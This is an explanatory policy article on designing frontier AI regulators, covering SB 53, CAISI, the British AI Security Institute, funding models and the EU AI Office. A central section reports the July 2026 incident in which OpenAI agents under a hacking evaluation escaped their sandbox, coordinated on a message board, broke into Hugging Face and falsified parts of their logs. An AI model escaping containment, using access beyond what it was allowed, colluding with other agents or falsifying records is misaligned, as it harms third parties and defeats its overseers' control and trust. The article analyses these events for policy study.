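# Agencies to monitor and restrict frontier AI development: design, politics and public justification

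## What a frontier AI regulator would do and what it would need

A frontier AI regulator is a government body that monitors how companies build the most capable artificial intelligence systems and has the legal power to restrict that work when it is dangerous. Governments already oversee aircraft, medicines, banks and power stations in roughly this way. As of early December 2026, the US Congress has not created such a body for AI, though a bill before it, the FRONTIER Act, would do so. The Commerce Department's testing institute, CAISI, evaluates models but cannot compel developers to do anything. The European Union's AI Office has had enforcement powers since August 2026.

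### Frontier models and the companies that train them

A frontier model is one of the most generally capable AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one. Frontier developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral and several Chinese companies.

A law needs a more precise definition than that. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that could have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. The word "could" matters because many precautions have to start before anyone knows what a model can do. The 24 authors, several of them employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, conceded that their definition was too loose for a statute. As a first approximation, they suggested a compute threshold, which would apply legal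 duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. They mentioned 10^26 operations, perhaps more than any model had used at the time.

California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, uses the same threshold. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) counts computation spent on later fine-tuning toward the total, and it defines a company as a frontier developer once the company starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold. "Large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have heavier duties. Any such threshold can miss dangerous models, because better data and algorithms can produce them with less computation, so a state department must review the definitions every year from 2027.

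These laws address catastrophic risk, which is the risk of mass casualties, very large damage or loss of human control over an AI system. Under SB 53, the risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

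### Why oversight would begin before release

Most AI rules govern how AI is used, for instance in policing or critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons why waiting until a frontier model is in use is too late. First, dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly during training, and nobody can test exhaustively for them. Second, safeguards on a released model can fail against determined users. Third, capabilities spread. In 2023 Meta gave selected researchers access to the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of LLaMA, and within a week users had posted them on public websites.

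The narrower case for regulating development itself is that thieves can steal a model before its release, and that companies use models internally, sometimes for months, and may never sell some of them. There are precedents for regulating at this stage. In the United States, an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone may test it, and laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must register with the federal government and submit to inspection, even if they never make a product.

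### Six powers, from weakest to strongest

Anderljung and colleagues proposed three building blocks for regulation: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and mechanisms to make developers comply. Much of the later design work starts from these building blocks, which can be broken down into six agency powers.

1. To receive information. Developers must tell the agency what they are training, how they assess its risks and what has gone wrong. Protected whistleblowers can supply what companies leave out.
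2. To test. The agency's staff, or outside evaluators that it appoints, examine the model and the security around it.
3. To set standards. The agency writes requirements for evaluation, containment and security, usually starting from the best existing practice in the industry.
4. To order corrections. The agency tells a developer to repair a particular failing, with fines or public naming behind the order.
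5. To suspend. An emergency order halts a model's training, testing or use because of serious and imminent danger.
6. To require permission in advance. Under licensing, the activity is forbidden until the government allows it.

A regulator can require a license only to release a model, as with medicines, or to develop one as well. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, where other approaches look inadequate, and that it might be excessive for the models that existed then.

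An agency's stronger powers, such as suspending a training run, depend on weaker ones, such as collecting information about training runs. Without that information, the agency will suspend the wrong run or none.

### Seven requirements

An agency needs seven things to be able to use its powers. The first is a secure budget, because an agency whose funding must be renewed each year can lose it over one unpopular decision. The second is technical staff. Anderljung and colleagues warn that a regulator that knows much less than the industry is liable to regulatory capture, meaning that it serves the companies it regulates instead of the public. Their suggested remedies include waiting periods before former officials may work for regulated companies. The agency also needs enough staff. When the EU's enforcement powers began, The Next Web reported that the unit responsible for using them had 36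 people.

The agency also needs access to company records and models, including models a company never intends to sell, and legal authority clear enough for its orders to survive a court challenge. It needs independence from the developers and from politicians who want a particular answer. It needs to act quickly, sometimes within days or hours. Finally, it needs to be able to explain publicly why it acted, on what evidence, and what would change its decision. Confidentiality can conflict with this last need. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, and the public will get only an anonymized yearly summary, starting in 2027.

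### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can clear a dangerous model or stop a safe one. Suppose that an agency puts the probability that a model is dangerous at *p*. Clearing a dangerous model costs *H*, and stopping a safe one costs *D*. If the agency wants the lowest expected cost, it should stop the model when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *D*, which is the same as saying

*p* > *D* / (*D* + *H*).

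If the harm a stop would prevent is 99 times as large as the loss from a needless stop, the agency should act once the probability of that harm exceeds 1 percent. If the two are equal, it should wait until the harm is more likely than not.

Much of the political dispute is about what values to put into this formula. People who think catastrophe is possible assign a very large *H*, so for them even a small *p* justifies intervention. Skeptics answer that the same reasoning would justify stopping almost anything, since nobody can measure *p* or *H* for an event that has never happened. When California considered SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, in 2024, Mission Local recounts that eight of the state's members of Congress wrote to the governor that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical", and he vetoed it.

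*D* is easy to underestimate. A needless stop delays useful products and can also delay research on making AI safe, a danger that Anderljung and colleagues single out. Compliance costs weigh most on small companies and so can strengthen the incumbents. An agency can lift a mistaken suspension next week, but it cannot recall a model whose weights are already public. This favors short, reversible measures, which keep *D* low while the agency learns more about *p*, as long as it does not keep renewing a suspension.

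### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent here is a model that can take actions through software tools without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off some of their safeguards to get a true reading. The test environment was supposed to be closed off from the internet. Agents got out through an internal service that supplied software packages, and went looking for material that would help them pass the test. About 1,200 agents found a message board that agents had improvised inside OpenAI's systems, and about 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI gives these dates:

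| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 8–13 | During training runs, agents without the files they need probe the internal service for a way out and begin to leave messages there for other agents. |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the service. At about this time an internal team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access. |
| June 26–27 | Agents in a hacking evaluation gain administrator rights over the service. An alarm sounds; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
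| July 5–7 | After the service fails, OpenAI discovers the compromise, takes the service offline and makes repairs. Hacking evaluations resume on July 7. |
| July 8–10 | Agents find new routes to the internet and collect exposed Hugging Face credentials. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| July 19–21 | A new alarm leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the intrusion. It stops the evaluation, informs Hugging Face and tells the public. |
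| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model chiefly responsible. |

An agency whose only power was to receive information would have learned something useful in May if developers had been required to report near misses in training and someone at OpenAI had recognized this as one. It is doubtful that anyone would have, since OpenAI says that even in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so testing would have helped only if it covered internal models, and a license required only for release would have been irrelevant.

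Standards look more promising at this stage. After the break-in, OpenAI blocked all outbound network access from the affected workloads and isolated them more strongly. It also concluded that the monitoring it applies to its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. A rule or a development license could have required these controls and that monitoring beforehand. An inspector probably would not have found the particular flaws, which nobody knew about, so the rule would have had to require several independent barriers, on the assumption that one would fail.

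The best opportunity to intervene came between July 5 and July 7, when OpenAI knew that agents under test had taken administrator control of part of its research infrastructure. An agency able to order corrections could have required proof that the environment was sealed before testing resumed, and one able to suspend testing could have kept the evaluations switched off in the meantime. An unnecessary order would only have delayed a test by some days. But the need for an order is clearer in hindsight, since OpenAI's own engineers had full access and thought their repairs were sufficient.

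Whether the agency would have heard in time depends on the reporting deadline. If a duty to report had covered the July 5 discovery, the report would have been due on July 10 under a five-day deadline, the day before the break-in began. Under a fifteen-day deadline, it would have been due on July 20, a week after the break-in ended.

No official could have kept up with the attack once it was under way. Agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator control of several clusters in under 13 hours, and OpenAI noticed nothing until July 19. An agency that already held a report from OpenAI might have connected it with Hugging Face's disclosure on July 16, four days before OpenAI made the connection. From July 20 OpenAI was shutting things down without being ordered to, so a suspension order would mainly have given the government a say in when they restarted.

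Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reports that Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the use of "rogue" and "loss of human control" to describe the incident. In her view, the system had the access to perform the task, and people were mistaking a faulty reward function for autonomy. If she is right, the case for engineering standards still holds, but the incident is weaker evidence that machines could escape human control.

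### Which reporting duties applied

SB 53 had been in force since January 1, 2026. It requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, said at a hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Three of the four kinds of incident in the statute require bodily injury, death or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and the hack caused none of these.

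The fourth kind is closer, since it covers a model that deceives its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* partly attributes the gap to an exclusion for safety evaluations. But the law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit this kind of deception, and OpenAI's was designed to elicit hacking. Because agents falsified parts of their activity logs, a lawyer could argue that the fourth kind applied, but the state did not take that view. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months, but these summaries are confidential.

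The position is less settled in Europe. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. This duty took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved, so OpenAI's deadline would have been about July 25.

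But the Act's duties apply only when a company places a model on the market, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out, and the main model never reached the market. The duties might still apply for two reasons. The explanatory text in the European Commission's *Recital 115* refers to incidents caused by a model's "development or use". And a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part in the attack with reduced safeguards, while OpenAI sold a safeguarded version to the public. KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but this doesn't establish whether any law required it to.

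Outsiders therefore learned what OpenAI chose to show them. It invited two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behavior. Both agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards and response had worked. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says they could examine the period from July 7 to 13, while Mission Local says it was June 26 to July 13. Neither period includes the warnings in May.

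OpenAI has since asked California to amend SB 53 so that developers must monitor models in training and evaluation for serious incidents, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. On November 16 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI replied in a statement to CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Bonta is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. He is also seeking to make the company install monitoring systems and secure its test environments, measures that an agency with the power to order corrections could have demanded on July 5.

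## Testing institutes without legal powers: the United States and Britain

The United States and Britain each have a government institute that tests frontier models. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's laboratory for measurement and standards. The British one, the AI Security Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). A developer can refuse to hand over a model, and can release a model even if a test goes badly. Of the six powers an agency could have, the institutes mainly exercise one, testing, and only with the developers' consent.

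The Biden administration founded CAISI in 2024 as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 to signal a turn away from "safety". According to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, the institute's work stayed much the same: it evaluates models, helps industry write voluntary standards and makes voluntary agreements with companies.

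### How far apart the budgets are

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a proposal for a larger American institute, puts the ratio at roughly one-tenth. Official figures can support either ratio, depending on the years compared.

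The statement accompanying the 2026 US spending law, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, allows "up to $10,000,000" for CAISI, out of at least $55 million for NIST's work on AI. NIST puts the CAISI figure at $11.0 million. In Britain, DSIT (2025) budgeted £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* uses a rate of about $1.34 to the pound, which makes £60 million about $81 million. CAISI's $10 million is about one-eighth of that, which matches AP's figure.

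The Federation of American Scientists does not show its calculation. The 2025/26 budget gives a ratio of one-ninth, which someone might round to one-tenth. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that supports the Trump administration, adds up everything the two governments have committed since the institutes began and finds a wider gap.

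| Basis of comparison | CAISI | British institute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget, 2026/27 | $10 million | £60 million (about $81 million) | 1 to 8 |
| Yearly budget, 2025/26 | $10 million | £66 million (about $89 million) | 1 to 9 |
| Total commitments so far | $30 million | over $330 million | 1 to 11 |

The gap is likely to widen. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for its institute, as AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported. If it spreads this evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28, the institute's total budget will be £100 million a year, about 13 times what CAISI has now. The Trump administration's budget request for fiscal 2027 would also raise CAISI's funding, from $11.0 million to $28.0 million, even though it would cut NIST's laboratory programs as a whole. But Congress doesn't have to grant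 the request, and AP was still reporting CAISI's budget as $10 million five weeks into that fiscal year.

The British institute can also plan further ahead. DSIT calls its funding figures a guide, but they run to 2030 and are meant to maintain current operations. CAISI has no regular appropriation of its own, according to the America First Policy Institute, so its managers can't be sure they will have the money next year to pay a researcher they hire today.

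### Staff, access and published results

According to the America First Policy Institute, CAISI has 20 to 30 full-time employees, most of them computer scientists, engineers and machine-learning specialists. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan gave CAISI 15 tasks, including testing whether models can help make chemical and biological weapons and coordinating a hackathon. The British institute says it has more than 100 technical staff.

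Official pay ceilings do not explain this difference. In 2025 the British institute advertised senior research posts at up to £145,000, about half of it a special allowance for technical talent on top of a civil-service salary. That is about $195,000, almost exactly the limit on ordinary federal salaries in the United States. But the British institute has a much larger budget, and technical salaries are generally lower in London than in San Francisco.

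Both institutes get access to models by agreement with developers. CAISI has memoranda of understanding and confidentiality agreements with companies including OpenAI and xAI. The British institute tests the most powerful models before release. An agreement may let testers send questions to a model and read its answers, or it may give them the weights, which some evaluations require. An institute that holds the weights of a frontier model becomes a target for foreign intelligence services. The Federation of American Scientists cites other researchers' estimate that a testing cluster would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, whereas Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,000. But the cluster would have to withstand attacks by hostile states, and the Federation cites an assessment that no existing data center or AI company is secure enough to do so. It concludes that without such a facility, CAISI could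 not hold weights safely and its evaluations would be severely limited.

Agents are harder to test than chatbots. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate agents, told AP that earlier methods checked only the result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. A tester who doesn't read every step can miss a serious mistake along the way. In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, someone who saw only a score on OpenAI's hacking test would not have known that agents had left the test environment to get it. Reading every step takes testers longer and requires the developer to hand over complete logs.

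The two institutes used to publish together, and in late 2024 they released joint evaluations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. CAISI later published research on how attackers can hijack AI agents and a comparison of Chinese and American models. In a December 2025 report, quoted in the encyclopedia entry *AI Security Institute*, the British institute found that models were "outperforming PhD-level researchers on scientific knowledge tests" and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work. CAISI stopped issuing public reports in June 2026.

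### CAISI in 2026

In April 2026 a former Anthropic researcher became CAISI's director, and within days the White House told him to resign. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal article. Chris Fall replaced him the same month. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, says that at about this time Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI: Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

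In May CAISI announced that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI. The White House had it remove the announcement while officials finished Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to submit new models for voluntary review. Trump signed the order in early June. Cairncross and other officials then told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the order into effect, though it could keep testing models internally. A national-security memo from the same week discussed threats from AI but did not list CAISI among the bodies responsible. Some administration officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

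Fall had led CAISI for about three months when his resignation became public on July 20 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In the same days, OpenAI was discovering that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Arvind Raman became CAISI's acting head while remaining director of NIST (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* explains that in September Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October The Information reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November two former officials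 described a looser arrangement to AP, in which CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISI still had no permanent director.

### Two readings of the White House line

Critics of the arrangement fear that the White House will alter or mute CAISI's findings to suit the technology industry. A president's staff could hold back a bad result for a friendly company or publicize one for a company the president dislikes. The second danger is more than hypothetical if the feud with Anthropic led to the April dismissal, as some believe. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told AP that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion. He thinks this pushes aside the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights, and that the government should explain its decisions in public.

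The opposing argument is that an evaluation does no good until somebody with authority acts on it. CAISI cannot restrict a model, but the president's staff can put pressure on a developer or propose an order. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown why CAISI's leaders should be closer to decisions. Others told AP that being closer to Trump could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Secrecy also has a legitimate use, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into computer systems could help someone repeat the attack.

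An informal reporting line gives the White House influence over CAISI but gives CAISI's director no right to be heard. CAISI could have influence without such a line. Under the Federation of American Scientists' plan, a statute would make the director of an enlarged CAISI the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council. The director could call emergency meetings of senior officials and put warnings in the president's daily intelligence brief. The institute would also report to Congress every year, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would review it after three years.

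So far, CAISI's loss is clearer than any gain. It stopped publishing in June, and AP found no increase in its funding by November. The new reporting line did not cause the halt in publication, which came before the reports about that change. But the halt shows how much control the White House already had over an institute that no statute protects.

David Sacks, then a White House AI adviser, raised a different objection. He warned that an overzealous testing process, whoever ran it, could slow the release of models and hinder innovation. OpenAI nonetheless lobbied to preserve CAISI's power, and the British industry association techUK says in *Budget Bytes* that it asked for more funding for the British institute. Companies may value expert testing and a single point of contact in government, and they may prefer an institute that cannot stop them to a regulator that can. Their support for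 CAISI is therefore weak evidence that they would accept an agency with legal powers.

### Why technical staff are hard to hire

Most federal employees are paid on the General Schedule, which had a maximum salary of $195,200 in 2025. The America First Policy Institute compares this with a median of more than $500,000 for software engineers at AI companies. It also mentions reports that Meta offered a few researchers packages worth as much as $1.5 billion, but the median is a better guide to what an ordinary evaluator gives up by working for the government.

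Bonuses can narrow the pay gap with industry but not close it. An agency can add up to 25 percent of salary, or 50 percent with approval from the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human-resources agency, but total pay may not exceed $250,600. Someone at the top of the General Schedule can therefore gain at most $55,400 and would still earn about half the industry median.

Hiring is also slow. Ordinary competitive rules require agencies to rank candidates by set procedures and meet interview quotas. Congress wrote exceptions for occupations in short supply, and the Office of Personnel Management has approved direct hiring, which skips most of these steps, for technical AI jobs through 2028. The America First Policy Institute concedes that direct hiring makes it easier to select candidates, and that attracting them is the harder problem.

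Some evaluations, such as those that use secret information about nuclear weapons, require a security clearance. Background investigations can take months, and generally only US citizens qualify. According to the America First Policy Institute, most employees of American AI developers are foreign nationals. If so, an institute that does classified work cannot hire most of the people with the most relevant experience.

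Conflict-of-interest rules can also make joining expensive for people who do qualify. Employees of AI companies take much of their pay in shares. Federal rules bar officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, so an engineer who joins CAISI may have to sell shares first. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell, and selling early can mean giving up most of their eventual value. The rules shouldn't just be waived for a testing institute, because a person whose savings depend on OpenAI should not be judging OpenAI's models. The director's dismissal in April shows that a past employer can also be a political handicap.

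### The remedies proposed

Many proposed remedies would use powers that already exist, so CAISI could adopt them without a new law. Agencies can hire into the "excepted service", which is outside the competitive hiring rules. They can borrow staff from universities and nonprofit organizations and share the cost. The Office of Personnel Management can grant "critical position pay", which lets an agency pay more than the usual ceiling for a job.

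The America First Policy Institute also wants Congress to copy a Pentagon program for "highly qualified experts". Agencies could each hire up to 20 AI experts outside the normal hiring rules and pay scales. This would not be enough for CAISI without more funding, because paying 20 people the industry median of $500,000 a year would take its whole annual budget of $10 million.

Short-term service is cheaper. The US Tech Force, which the Office of Personnel Management announced in December 2025, places cohorts of 1,000 technical fellows in federal agencies for one or two years. It received over 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. The America First Policy Institute would give CAISI preferential access to the fellows. It also proposes a reserve of people who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping their private jobs. Reservists could help agencies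 adopt AI tools, but should not test models that their employers built or compete with. Fellows have a milder conflict of interest, because those who plan to return to industry in a year have a reason not to offend it.

### Proposals for a larger institute

The Federation of American Scientists has the most detailed plan, which it calls "CAISI+". The institute would have 80 to 150 technical staff and would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. It would test models for dangerous capabilities and for behavior such as deception, assess emergencies, and research ways to make AI reliable and secure. Its secure computing facility would take longest to build, so the Federation wants work on it to start first. In the meantime, CAISI would borrow time on classified computers at the national laboratories.

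Paying all the technical staff $500,000 would cost $40 million at the smaller size and $75 million at the larger, about half or more of the operating budget in either case. The plan therefore probably assumes lower pay, and it relies on special hiring authorities and retention bonuses to make up some of the difference.

A larger institute would still have to ask for access, because the plan leaves legal powers for later. It would have the White House study whether the government needs mandatory incident reports backed by subpoenas, guaranteed access to models, or oversight of computing power, and then tell Congress which of these require legislation.

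The America First Policy Institute proposes a similar budget, $50 million to $100 million a year, but for different work. It wants CAISI to advise other agencies, watch foreign competitors and help American companies win the AI race. If CAISI serves as the industry's "front door" to government, as the group puts it, it may find it harder to report that one of those companies has built something dangerous. Still, two groups with different politics have concluded that the present budget is several times too small.

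The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House discussion draft of June 2026, would write CAISI into statute and authorize $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. Putting CAISI in statute would make it more permanent, because neither a president nor a cabinet secretary could then abolish it or change its purpose without Congress. The draft would keep CAISI's standards voluntary and preempt some state laws.

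Logan Koepke, of the nonprofit Upturn, asked in AP's article what government testing is for if developers also test their own models and hire outside evaluators. One answer is that a government institute can use classified knowledge, such as details of weapon design, that private evaluators don't have. It also doesn't depend on the developer for its next contract. But its findings must reach somebody outside the company, and CAISI's findings have not reached the public since June.

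Britain is building some new functions alongside its institute. Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports that the October budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue agents. The unit could have its own staff ready to investigate a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but funding alone does not give it the right to see a company's records.

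### Annual appropriations or fees on industry

All these proposals rely on appropriations, so elected legislators set the agency's budget each year and the agency doesn't depend on money from the companies it tests. But legislators can also cut that budget or neglect the agency. The Federation of American Scientists would reduce this risk with a five-year authorization and a multi-year appropriation that gives CAISI its own line. A more radical change would be to have developers fund the agency.

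By law, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must recover nearly all of its budget, apart from certain excluded activities, from the companies it regulates. In fiscal 2025 the budget was about $944 million, and fees covered more than four-fifths of it. The annual fee for each operating power reactor was more than $5 million, and applicants also paid a little over $300 per staff hour for reviews. Hourly billing can deter newcomers, and it gives the regulator no financial reason to finish quickly. Congress lowered the hourly rate for developers of advanced reactors in a 2024 law.

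The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies fees since 1992. An application that included clinical data cost about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026, and companies also pay yearly fees on drugs already on the market. User fees of all kinds supply nearly half of the FDA's budget and most of what it spends on reviewing human medicines. In return, the agency commits to deadlines, which it negotiates with the industry every five years before Congress renews the program.

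Researchers disagree about whether this arrangement has biased the FDA. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the agency approved in the two months before a deadline with those it approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to leave the market later for safety reasons or to need a severe new warning. FDA officials disputed the data. If the finding is right, it suggests that the deadlines caused the harm more than the fees did, because companies paid fees for both groups of drugs.

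Faster approval also helps patients. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008) that quicker access to drugs under the fee program had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe had caused the loss of at most about 56,000. The estimated net benefit may not carry over to frontier AI, where one wrong clearance could do far more damage than one unsafe drug and a recall may be impossible. An AI agency would be safer charging fees without promising the industry a decision by a fixed date.

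An agency that collects fees still depends on Congress. Both the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the FDA need an appropriation law before they can spend what they collect. But fees give legislators less political reason to cut the agency, since doing so saves taxpayers little.

For AI, a levy on revenue would be simple to calculate. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearly $70 billion, and Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's was over $65 billion. A levy of 0.1 percent would raise about $70 million from the first and $65 million from the second:

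0.001 × ($70 billion + $65 billion) = $135 million a year.

That is more than 13 times CAISI's present budget and within the Federation of American Scientists' range for operating costs, though it would not also cover the facility in the first year. The companies would pay one dollar for every thousand they take in. However, the revenue figures are unaudited, and both reports rely on unnamed sources. Annualized revenue also scales up a recent short period to a full year. For a fast-growing company, the result is more than it earned over the past twelve months, so a levy on audited accounts would at first raise less.

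A percentage levy would give the agency a small stake in the companies' sales. If an emergency order cost OpenAI a tenth of its revenue, the agency would lose $7 million, or about 5 percent of its income. The nuclear regulator's method, under which Congress would set the agency's budget and the companies would split the bill, avoids most of this. With a budget of $100 million split in proportion to revenue, OpenAI would pay about $52 million and Anthropic about $48 million. If OpenAI's sales then fell, Anthropic would pay a larger share, but the agency's budget would stay the same.

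The system would be fair only if more companies paid, and some are hard to charge by revenue. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so the law would have to define what share of that revenue counts as income from AI. A developer that kept its best model for internal use might report no revenue from it. Charging by the computation used in training would cover that case, but the agency would need reliable reports of how much each company had used.

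CAISI can't impose any such charge without a statute. Voluntary contributions are a poor substitute because a company can stop them when it dislikes a decision, whereas it would owe a compulsory levy whatever the agency decided. In Britain, OpenAI and Anthropic are giving the government's new biosecurity initiative up to £200 million in model credits and access, according to techUK. That is more than three times the AI Security Institute's yearly budget.

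## A regulator with statutory powers: the European AI Office

The European AI Office can compel developers to answer questions and give it access to their models, which neither CAISI nor the British institute can do. The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It enforces the parts of the EU's 2024 AI Act that cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. National authorities enforce most of the rest of the Act.

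### Which models have "systemic risk"

The Act applies to every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Companies face the strictest duties for models with "systemic risk", which match the capabilities of the most advanced models and could harm public health, safety or society on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

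A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold can argue that it is less dangerous than its training compute suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because it has very many users. This partly answers the objection that compute thresholds miss some dangerous models, but somebody has to notice such a model before the Commission can designate it.

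A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that a model will pass it. Companies reserve computing power before a large training run begins, so they usually know in advance that a model will pass. The Office should therefore hear about a new frontier model while it is still in training, if the developer plans to sell it in Europe.

### The duties and the Code of Practice

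Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model has systemic risk, the developer must also test it, including with deliberate attacks, and reduce the risks found. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and cyberattack. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on sale before August 2, 2025.

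The EU's AI Act covers risks beyond those in California's SB 53. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among them.

The Act describes these duties in a few lines, and the Code of Practice turns them into procedures. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. These developers write a safety framework, a plan for finding and limiting the most serious risks from their models, and decide in advance how much risk they will accept. Before releasing a model, they send the Office a report on it, and they usually have to bring in outside evaluators.

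Signing the Code is voluntary. It gives a company a recognized way to show that it complies with the Act, and a company that doesn't sign must find another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed. Meta refused in July 2025, but the Act still binds it.

Under this arrangement, companies set their own limits and report their own results. In an open letter, three nonprofit groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers object that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the signatories want the EU to be able to check these claims, for instance about how much computation a company used or how a model performed in tests.

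### The enforcement powers, step by step

The Commission has had its enforcement powers since August 2, 2026, and normally starts with a request for information. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. A regulation that took effect on August 10 (text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, 2026) allows the Commission to demand the model's weights, its source code and access to the computers that run it. Evaluators can get as much access as the developer's own employees, or more. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging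 so that the company can't watch what the evaluators do.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do this work. It must consider whether an expert has had a contract with the developer or a competitor in the previous 12 months, and the developer may object that an expert is not independent. Holding model weights also creates the security problem that the Federation of American Scientists described for CAISI. The Commission is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

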